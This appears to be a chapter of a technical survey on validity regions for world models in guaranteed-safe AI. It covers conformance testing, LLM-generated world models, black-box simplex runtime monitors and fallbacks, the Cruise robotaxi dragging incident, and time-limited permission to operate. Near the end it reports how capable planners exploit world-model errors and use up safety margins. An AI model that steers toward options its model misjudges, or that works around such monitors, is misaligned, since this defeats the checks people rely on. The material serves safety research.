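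Physical knowledge can extend one test result to untested conditions. Biglari and Denil give the example of a heavy machine braking on a slope. If it cannot stop safely at 15,220 kg on a 19-degree incline, heavier machines on steeper slopes will fail too. If it stops safely at 22,330 kg on 6 degrees, so will lighter machines on gentler slopes. For the braking model, the hardest case in D is a level road with a friction of exactly 0.6, so tests at that corner could support the statement for the whole region. This works only if more friction and steeper climbs never make braking worse and nothing else affects it. The overheated brakes show how such an assumption can fail.

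### Enlarging the model until it contains the data

Engineers can also change the model to fit the tests. A model is *reachset-conformant* if, at each time step, it allows every output that the real system can produce. The real system therefore cannot produce any output that the model rules out, so a proof that the model never collides also holds for the real system. Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich has worked with colleagues on building such models for robots.

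Suppose the engineers' best estimate of the vehicle's deceleration is 0.7g, but 99 recorded manoeuvres gave values from 0.62g to 0.81g. The smallest fix is to let the model return any value in that range, so the proof must hold even at 0.62g. As with conformal prediction, if the next manoeuvre is exchangeable with those on record, its deceleration has a 1 in 100 chance of falling below the range.

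Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, automate this repair. They leave the engineers' equations as they are and add sets of possible disturbances and errors. They solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find sets that enclose all the recordings while keeping the model's range of behaviour small. The range needs to be small because a model that allows every behaviour is always conformant but can't be used to prove anything.

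Their method also covers two stricter relations. *Trace conformance* requires the model to reproduce every complete sequence of outputs, and *simulation conformance* requires it to reproduce the internal states as well. Lützow and colleagues use a pendulum at rest to explain why sequences matter. A single disturbance moves the pendulum to an angle of a or −a, and it is still there at the next measurement. The possible readings at each time are therefore a and −a. A model in which the pendulum always switches sides between the measurements would be reachset-conformant, although the real pendulum never does this. A proof in that model that some angle is out of reach would also hold for the real pendulum, but a proof that the two readings differ would not. The stricter relations allow proofs of more kinds of property to transfer to the real system, but they usually need a more pessimistic model,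 and simulation conformance also needs measurements of the internal state.

Lützow and colleagues derive limits on the probability that new behaviour falls outside the model. The limits don't depend on the shape of the data's distribution, but new runs must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. On two simulated systems and on measurements from an industrial robot, their models covered unseen behaviour more reliably than simpler methods did, with similar or smaller sets.

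### Two robots that hit a surface

The method must handle abrupt changes when a robot touches something. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, studied two robot arms, with reaches of 76 cm and 104 cm, that each move in a plane with three degrees of freedom. Each arm struck a rigid surface and withdrew, following seven two-second motion plans with vertical speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 m/s and random sideways movement and rotation. Each arm repeated each plan five times, for 70 runs in all, and each test case contained 2,000 measurements.

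The model is a *hybrid automaton*, which switches between several sets of equations. One set describes free motion, and the other describes contact, treating the surface as a stiff spring with damping. Each set has an "invariant", the region of states in which its equations are valid. This widely used formalism can therefore already express a validity region, but it does not define what happens next from a state outside every invariant.

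The data also helped to draw the boundary between these regions. Tang and Althoff's program adjusted the heights at which contact begins and ends, along with the other parameters, to find the values that required the least added uncertainty for the model to enclose the recordings. Badly placed boundaries make the equations fit poorly and so require more uncertainty. They report that the resulting models capture the robots' variation and could save much of the testing that now takes hours after even a small change to a system.

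### Two meanings of "conformant"

The word "conformant" can refer to two different claims. In *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021), a model of a physical robot is conformant if it encloses the measurements from a particular series of test cases, which a program can confirm from the files. Lützow and colleagues define conformance over every test case in which the system can be operated, and a safety proof needs this broader claim. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that engineers can check conformance for a finite number of samples but cannot use them to prove it in general. A validity statement that uses the word should therefore specify which claim it makes.

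Enlarging a model makes it more cautious, which helps only where the model already predicts fairly well. If the engineers add one recording from an icy road, the vehicle's range of deceleration extends down to 0.2g, and the longest stopping distance from 10 m/s rises from 8.2 m to 25.5 m. The proof that the vehicle stops within 12 m then fails for dry roads too, unless the model can tell the two kinds of road apart. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI make the same point about software. They argue that a cautious model would forbid running any code at all if it could not distinguish harmless code from code that exploits an unknown flaw.

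### Asking only whether the decision stays right

A model can be inaccurate and still lead to the right action. At a friction of 0.5, for instance, the braking model predicts too short a stopping distance, but the vehicle still stops within the available 12 m. Biglari and Denil build their definition of a validity region on this idea. If m_h is a trusted, detailed model and m_s a simpler one, the region is

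V = { x in F : decision(m_h(x)) = decision(m_s(x)) },

where F contains the situations that satisfy known constraints. If the decision is a number, such as a speed, the two may differ by up to a set tolerance.

In the highway example, a vehicle surrounded by six other cars has to decide whether to change lanes. The detailed model gives every car its own controller, while the simple one assumes constant acceleration. A program searches for the edge of the region by repeatedly halving an interval. Locating the edge to within a metre on a 100 m stretch takes about seven comparisons instead of a hundred. The program runs this search for each car's position, then for its speed at each valid position, and then for its acceleration.

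Halving works only if there is a single edge. The program assumes, for example, that if the simple model is valid for a car at some distance ahead, it is valid for all greater distances. An isolated pocket of disagreement further out would be included in the declared region untested. Biglari and Denil also restrict the example to speeds of at least 6 m/s and gaps of at least 30 m, and they concede that one case study cannot support general conclusions.

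A region of this kind applies to only one decision. For an obstacle 12 m away, the braking model leads to the right choice down to a friction of about 0.42, but for one 10 m away the limit is 0.51. If engineers reuse the model for another purpose, they have to search for a new region. Engineers could compare decisions against recordings of real traffic instead of the detailed model, but they could no longer use the quick search by halving, because it depends on choosing each situation to test and a recording contains only the situations that occurred.

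### Deriving the model from physics

Tests cover samples, whereas a derivation can cover every state at once. This is the attraction of deriving the world model as a sound abstraction of physical law, the level 4 approach described earlier. Dalrymple and colleagues write the soundness condition as

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g.

Here f is the detailed dynamics, g is the coarse dynamics, and a is the relation that links detailed states to coarse ones. Operations run from left to right, and ⪯ means "is covered by".

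Deriving a formula from physics can reduce how much engineers have to measure. In the braking formula, the vehicle's mass cancels out, so they don't have to test empty and loaded vehicles separately. This assumes that the coefficient of friction does not depend on load. For real tyres it does, slightly, so the assumption needs a margin and some measurements to justify it. Engineers also still need experiments to find the properties of rubber, ice and brake pads.

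People disagree about how far such derivations could reach. Supporters point out that known physical law agrees with experiment for practically everything that happens on Earth, and that every branch of engineering has models with known limits. Critics answer that the steps between the levels are seldom derivations. Nobody has calculated how water freezes from quantum theory alone, without using measurements of water to choose the approximations. The critics seem right about present practice, even if the underlying theory is complete.

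The method works best for devices that people have designed in layers, and the standard example is a chip. Its digital logic rests on a model of circuits, which rests on a model of materials, and designers follow rules that keep the layers apart. But even here the boundary can be wrong. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring bits flip, which cannot happen in the digital model. The digital model's validity region therefore excludes some patterns of memory access, but for years nobody declared this. Once engineers know the harmful patterns, they can try to prove that a program never produces them. They could have predicted the effect from physics, but only if they had thought to look for it.

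In some settings, engineers can make the environment match the model. A warehouse owner can keep the floor dry and level and test it every morning, which supports the braking proof more than a better theory of tyres would. This isn't possible on public roads.

### World models that AI systems write

Writing and checking models by hand for every situation would take too long, so several groups have used language models to write them. Their results show that a formal check can establish little about whether a model describes the right thing.

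Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, gave five language models written descriptions of nine simple games. Each language model, with its reasoning mode off, had to turn every description into a formal model with players, states, actions and probabilities three times. Of the 135 formal models, 134 passed a mechanical audit, which checked, for example, that they ran and that the probabilities added up to one. Only 28 matched the researchers' reference model exactly. In the table, coverage is the share of the reference that a generated model reproduced, and precision is the share of the generated model that the reference supports.

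| Language model | Passed the audit | Exact matches | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 27 | 1 | 31% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 of 27 | 4 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 of 27 | 8 | 56% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 of 27 | 9 | 53% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 of 27 | 6 | 43% | 41% |

The main error in the games was adding structure. For one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 invented bid amounts that the instructions had ruled out, and its world model grew to 101 states. Extra possibilities can make a safety proof needlessly pessimistic, but they can also give the system options that don't exist. In a separate set of 11 open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly left out elements that the researchers expected. Omissions are more dangerous for a safety proof, because something may then happen that the world model excludes.

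An automated checklist of required and forbidden content exposed these differences no better than the audit did, and all 135 game models passed it. Changing only the country named in a description barely affected the checklist scores but could change the model considerably. For one workplace scenario, Llama generated a world with 8 states when the description named India and 16 when it named the United States.

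These figures probably overstate the number of real mistakes. The comparison penalises a model for dividing a situation more finely than the reference does, even if both are correct, and it looks only three steps ahead. When all five language models departed from the reference on the same game, Djaffal and colleagues suspect that the description allowed several reasonable models. They also did not test whether the differences would lead a planner to act unsafely. Still, nobody could have identified the 28 exact matches from the audit results alone.

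*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) reports better results in worlds whose rules people can write down. A language model turns the rules into a program. The system accepts the program if it runs in a sandbox without breaking declared conditions on a set of test states, and a second language model may also review it. In three small worlds, such as a queue of patients whose condition worsens as they wait, the accepted programs made no errors in 24 runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted one step at a time made at least one error in every run.

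The researchers judged these programs against rules they had written themselves. A perfect score therefore means that a program follows the stated rules for a queue of patients, but those rules may not describe a real hospital. Schwoebel and colleagues argue that verified code mostly relocates the gap between model and world, leaving error in the specification and in perception, the step that turns observations into the model's variables. The check's reliability also depends on the quality of the programs it receives. When a much weaker language model wrote them, the check accepted all of them, although none was correct in every branch.

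For validity regions, this relocation removes one source of error, the accumulation of small mistakes over many steps, and leaves a list of rules that people can read. But showing that those rules hold in a given ward or on a given road requires the same evidence as before.

### What evidence a statement could carry

Braun and colleagues note that a model's credibility cannot be produced objectively, but can be supported by arguments about the model's validity. A validity statement could therefore include its evidence in a form that programs can partly check.

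| Evidence | What a program can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | every listed run lies in D and within the model's predictions | whether the sensors were accurate and the list is complete |
| Sampling method | the error limit follows from the number of tests and failures | whether the tests were independent and resembled actual use |
| Reference model | both models agree wherever someone compared them | whether the reference is right about the world |
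| Software used | the proof relies on compatible methods and versions | whether the software is sound, unless it has its own proof |
| Dates | the statement has not expired, and D is older than the test data | whether conditions have changed since the tests |
| Responsible party | the digital signature is genuine | whether the signatory is competent and honest |

The entry for software matters because engineers may enclose their data using one approximate method of computing the model's reachable set and later verify safety with another, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* explains. The safety result carries over if the second method is the same as the first or overestimates the set further. If the second method is tighter, it may exclude behaviour that the engineers recorded. A program could detect a mismatch between the methods from their names and versions.

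Dates can expose some misuse of statistics. If D is older than the test data, the engineers can't have chosen it to exclude failures in that data. They could also sign a list of planned tests before carrying them out, and a program could then report any test without a result. Neither check would catch someone who invents the measurements.

The right kind of evidence depends on the model. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes physics-based simulators, which may come with explicit validity assumptions, from learned ones, which depend on their data and on how well they generalise. For a learned model, the validity statement would have to describe the training data and include tests on separate data, with results for rare states as well as an average.

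A named party matters most when the model is a black box. Suppliers sometimes deliver a simulation model only as compiled code, to protect their intellectual property. Braun and colleagues point out that it is hard to establish whether such a model satisfies its contract, because that requires a description of its behaviour. The user's program can then check only that the supplier's declared guarantee is strong enough for the job. If a tyre model is wrong below 5 °C and the supplier never tested it there, the user can at least tell from the signature whom to ask.

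## Whether anything safe can be done once the region has been left

If a monitor reports that the system has left its validity region D, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling the AI system. They recognise that this can also be dangerous. A self-driving car, for example, can't safely lose its controller in traffic. They therefore want a guaranteed-safe system to have a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

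Such a backup is a *fallback controller*, a simpler system that takes over when engineers can no longer trust the main one. In Dalrymple and colleagues' vehicle example, the backup has the smaller set of safety rules mentioned earlier and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. There can be several levels of backup, and monitors should trigger each one when they predict it will be needed.

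ARIA's 2024 thesis proposes a slightly different backup, a policy that takes over whenever verification of the main policy fails. The backup should meet the same safety specification in a wider variety of situations than the main policy, although it performs somewhat worse. ARIA later dropped the machine-learning work that included training such policies.

A backup can cover a wider region by guaranteeing less or by performing less well. If the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s with an obstacle 12 m ahead, and the backup can only brake and must work down to a friction coefficient of 0.1, it can guarantee only that any collision happens at no more than 8.8 m/s. It can guarantee that there is no collision only if the vehicle was already travelling more slowly.

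### The simplex architecture

Control engineers have a standard design for such handovers, the simplex architecture. An unverified "advanced" controller normally runs the system, a verified "baseline" controller stands by, and a decision module switches to the baseline controller if the advanced one could soon cause a safety violation. The module has to check beyond the next state, because a vehicle one metre from a wall at full speed hasn't hit it yet but can't stop in time. Verifying the baseline controller is the hard part. Engineers can compute a suitable one for linear systems with linear limits, but there is no direct method for nonlinear systems.

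*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the baseline controller in advance. The architecture's decision module always stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked as a recovery plan. The plan must be *permanently safe*, which means that the system stays within its limits while it carries out the commands and then repeats the last one for ever, under any disturbances the model allows. For a car, the last command could be to remain parked.

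Each step of operation goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller adds recovery commands after it, which makes a candidate plan.
3. The decision module uses a model of the system to check whether the candidate is permanently safe. If it is, the candidate replaces the stored plan. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan, unless it is the only one left.
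5. The system moves to its next state.

The system therefore carries out the advanced controller's proposal only if it could still recover afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the stored plan until a new proposal passes the check.

The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe in the current state. The decision module may replace it, but only with another permanently safe plan. After the system carries out the first command, the remaining commands are permanently safe in the new state, because otherwise the whole plan would not have been permanently safe. So if the system starts with a permanently safe plan, it always has one, and it never leaves its limits. This is true even if both controllers are faulty.

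A decision module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one. Under it, the advanced controller stays in charge throughout if three conditions hold: all its commands leave a way to recover, the baseline controller always finds a safe plan when there is one, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture in simulation. In one test, twelve robots had to cross a circle to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The decision module fell back on a stored plan ten times, and all the robots arrived without coming closer than 1.724 units. In another test, F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle, and the decision module required them to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The aircraft's baseline controller was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance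 system for two aircraft, which the researchers had adapted to handle many.

| Aircraft | Smallest separation, neural networks alone | Smallest separation, black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

These are good results for two controllers that both made mistakes, but the induction shows that the remaining commands are permanently safe in the new state only if the model allowed that state. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their checks under uncertainty need an accurate model, but they don't consider this overly burdensome because conventional control theory needs one too. In the aircraft tests, the decision module checked plans with the same model that moved the simulated aircraft, so the condition held automatically.

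The check can allow for some error. In one robot test, the decision module assumed that each component of every robot's position and velocity could deviate by up to 0.02 at every step, and the check still took only about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. But the 0.02 limit is also a claim about the world, and the recovery plan can be trusted only as far as the evidence supports that limit.

### Braking as the fallback

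The vehicle's obvious recovery plan is to brake fully and remain stopped. Suppose it uses black-box simplex, makes ten decisions a second, and relies on the original braking model, which assumes a friction coefficient of at least 0.6. It is travelling at 10 m/s, and its main controller tries to keep it moving for as long as possible, perhaps because it plans to change lanes.

The model's stopping distance is 8.5 m, and the vehicle covers 1 m between decisions. The decision module lets the vehicle continue when the obstacle is 12, 11 and 10 m away, because it could still stop in time after another metre. At 9 m, another metre would leave only 8 m, so the vehicle brakes.

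On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the vehicle then hits the obstacle at 8.0 m/s. If it had braked at 12 m, it would have hit the obstacle at 7.3 m/s. The recovery check made the collision slightly worse because it let the vehicle use up distance that the model counted as spare.

To repair this, the engineers can run the recovery check with a much lower friction. With a friction of 0.1 and 12 m of clear road, the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop is

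v = √(2 × 0.1 × 9.81 × 12) ≈ 4.9 m/s.

The limit was 11.8 m/s with a friction of 0.6, so the wider fallback cuts the vehicle's maximum speed by more than half. The lower limit applies on dry roads too, because the vehicle must already be driving slowly when it reaches the ice. To keep its speed of 10 m/s, it would need 51 m of clear road ahead.

Engineers could make the fallback less restrictive by requiring the larger margin only in cold weather. It would then be safe only if the thermometer was accurate and there was no oil on the road in summer. Even a fallback that always assumes a friction coefficient of 0.1 can fail, because wet ice can be more slippery than that.

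### The Cruise accident

Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a safe plan for an autonomous car could be to pull over and stop. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco attempted a manoeuvre of this kind and dragged an injured pedestrian about 6 m.

The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The company hired a law firm to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise filed the results with California's public utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

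A human driver had hit the pedestrian on a crossing and thrown her into the taxi's lane. The taxi started to brake a quarter of a second before it struck her at 8.3 m/s (18.6 mph). A front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped with her underneath 1.8 seconds after the impact.

The software could then make an emergency stop, which would have kept the taxi where it was, or an "outermost lane stop", which would move it out of traffic. The choice depended on which part of the taxi had been hit. The collision detection system inferred this from tracking data recorded just before the impact, when the taxi's laser sensors could detect little more than the pedestrian's raised leg. The leg was bent out towards the next lane, and the system wrongly inferred a side impact, for which the rules prescribed the outermost lane stop.

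The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop. The taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after coming to rest and reached 3.4 m/s (7.7 mph).

Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never identified or tracked them. The manoeuvre ended because one rear wheel was rotating differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Without that, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 m, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

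Before the taxi's second movement, the software misjudged where the object in the collision was, and this one wrong value was enough to select the wrong fallback. Exponent's analysis doesn't support the conclusion that the taxi needed better recognition of people for this movement, because after a collision the software already treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

The manoeuvre had its own validity region, which excluded any situation with a person under the vehicle. The software judged whether it was inside that region using the same object tracking and map as the main system, so the manoeuvre was not a backup with weaker assumptions. The wheel-speed comparison is closer to what such a backup needs, because it worked without a correct account of what had happened.

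Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the goal of such a manoeuvre, only means a stable stop that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily minimise it. Koopman recommends that after a collision a vehicle stay still until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone underneath, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the taxi was already moving.

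Staying put can also cause problems. Stranded Cruise taxis had previously blocked streets and obstructed emergency services, and Koopman thinks criticism of this may have encouraged the design. Neither stopping nor pulling over is always safer, so a rule for choosing between them needs some knowledge of the situation, and that knowledge is in doubt once the system has left the region.

The experts also differ on the first impact. Exponent says in its summary that the taxi might not have been able to avoid it even if it had reacted to the other car's collision. Koopman, citing a calculation elsewhere in Exponent's analysis, says that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have prevented contact. Either way, the taxi could have avoided dragging the pedestrian, since it had already stopped.

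Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise stated that the taxi would have remained stationary with the new version, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The recall corrected the software's response to a situation that Cruise's engineers now knew about. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation with that document.

### Actions that nobody can take back

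A vehicle at least has a state in which it can usually wait safely. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications and name a backup only for the autonomous vehicle. The other seven include an agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments, and a system that designs geoengineering schemes to stabilise the climate.

Suppose the medical agent recommends a drug, and a monitor later detects that the patient had a rare condition outside the model's validity region. Switching to a more cautious agent helps the next patient but cannot undo a dose that this patient has already taken. Similarly, disabling an agent that designed a geoengineering scheme does not remove the scheme's effects, which may last for decades.

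Under black-box simplex, an action is acceptable only if a permanently safe plan exists afterwards. For an irreversible action, the model must therefore already show that all the action's lasting consequences are acceptable. The recovery check then adds no protection beyond the original safety proof, because both rely on the same prediction.

The useful fallback in such cases is not to act in the first place. The medical agent can decline to recommend a drug and refer the patient to a doctor if anything about the case lies outside D. This fits ARIA's way of specifying harm, which compares what happens with what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless. A patient may die without treatment, and once an AI system is running a power grid, stopping is a drastic action.

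Sometimes people can also divide an irreversible action into smaller ones. A doctor can start with a low dose and watch the response, just as the vehicle in an earlier example tested its brakes while the obstacle was still far away. This works only if the harm appears quickly and grows with the dose, so it would not reveal that a drug causes cancer twenty years later.

### Permission that expires

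Dalrymple and colleagues also propose limiting how long a system may operate before it must be verified again. If engineers can't verify it by then, it shuts down or goes into a safe mode. A shorter period makes the proof easier because it has to cover fewer steps. ARIA likewise wanted policies whose guarantees cover a finite period.

The benefit depends on what happens at each renewal. If the earlier vehicle, which has a 2% chance of leaving D in each hour of driving, gets permission for one hour at a time, each proof has to allow for only a 2% chance of exit. But if renewal is automatic, its chance of leaving D over 100 hours is still 87%.

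Renewal helps when it brings in new information. Suppose someone checks the weather forecast and the state of the roads before each hour, refuses permission when they look bad, and prevents three quarters of the exits. The chance of leaving the region falls to 0.5% per hour, or 39% over 100 hours of driving. Short periods are useful because forecasts for the next hour are more accurate than forecasts for the next week.

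A system also needs a fallback for when its permission to operate expires. A vehicle's permission could run out on a motorway, so the proof for each period should show that the vehicle will be parked or able to park when the period ends. For a power grid, a human operator or another controller would have to be ready to take over.

Time limits don't help much with irreversible actions. Permission for one hour restricts when the medical agent may give advice, but not how long the advice affects the patient, so the proof has to cover the consequences for as long as they last.

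### Whether capable planners make exits more likely

Outside events, such as a road freezing, can take an AI system out of the region, but so can the system's own actions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the use of powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, and conclude that developers should assume the distribution of inputs will shift. They use this to argue against relying on tests, but the argument applies equally to a world model that engineers have checked against past data.

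For example, engineers may have good records of a quiet mountain road. If a route planner sends a thousand vehicles a day along the road because it is quiet, the road becomes busy, its tarmac wears, and the records no longer describe it. The better the planner is at finding quiet roads, the sooner this happens.

Planners can also favour routes the model gets wrong without anyone intending it, as the policy in *Deep SPI* did, and more search makes this more likely. Suppose a model is badly wrong about 1 in 1,000 routes, and each error makes a dangerous route look better than every correctly modelled one. A planner that picks the best-looking route from a list will choose a dangerous one whenever the list includes one.

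| Routes compared | Chance of choosing a dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

The model is equally accurate in every row, and only the amount of search differs. An error rate that engineers measured with a weak planner can therefore be far too low for a strong one. Real errors are rarely this extreme, but more search still raises the error rate whenever the model's mistakes make some options look better than they are.

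One remedy, used by the 2020 method MOReL, is to penalise a planner for entering unknown states, much as a worst-case proof counts leaving the region as harm. Experiments by Seo and colleagues (2025) and by Cao and Bansal (2026) suggest that such penalties help only to the extent that the system can recognise what is unknown. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, for example, a penalty based on disagreement among predictors would have had little effect, because the predictors all made the same mistake.

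Removing the faulty model at run time may not be enough either. Some policies learn from trajectories a world model generated, then run without it. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that these policies can retain the model's biases. A fallback trained on the same trajectories could share the main policy's mistakes.

Another remedy is to ask for less optimisation. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because this relieves the pressure to keep optimising. The task's goal can also be set this way. Suppose 0.1% of routes are dangerous, and half of all routes, including all the dangerous ones, look good enough. A planner that takes the first good-enough route it finds has a 0.2% chance of choosing a dangerous one, however many routes exist.

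Greater capability can also help. If the specification counts exits as failures, a better planner will be better at avoiding the exits its model predicts and at keeping a way to recover. But it can't avoid exits the model leaves out, and it can improve its performance by using any margin the rules allow. With four aircraft, black-box simplex let the advanced controller fly straighter routes, and the smallest separation fell from 5,342 feet to 1,600, just above the limit of 1,500. With fifteen aircraft, it fell to within half a foot of the limit, a distance an aircraft in that test covers in less than a thousandth of a second.

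An efficient planner will therefore often operate close to the point where recovery is only just possible, and a small error in the recovery model can make the fallback fail. Engineers need to reserve a margin that the planner can't use. The aircraft had a margin of 1,000 feet for model error, because its limit was 1,500 feet and a near collision means a separation of less than 500 feet.
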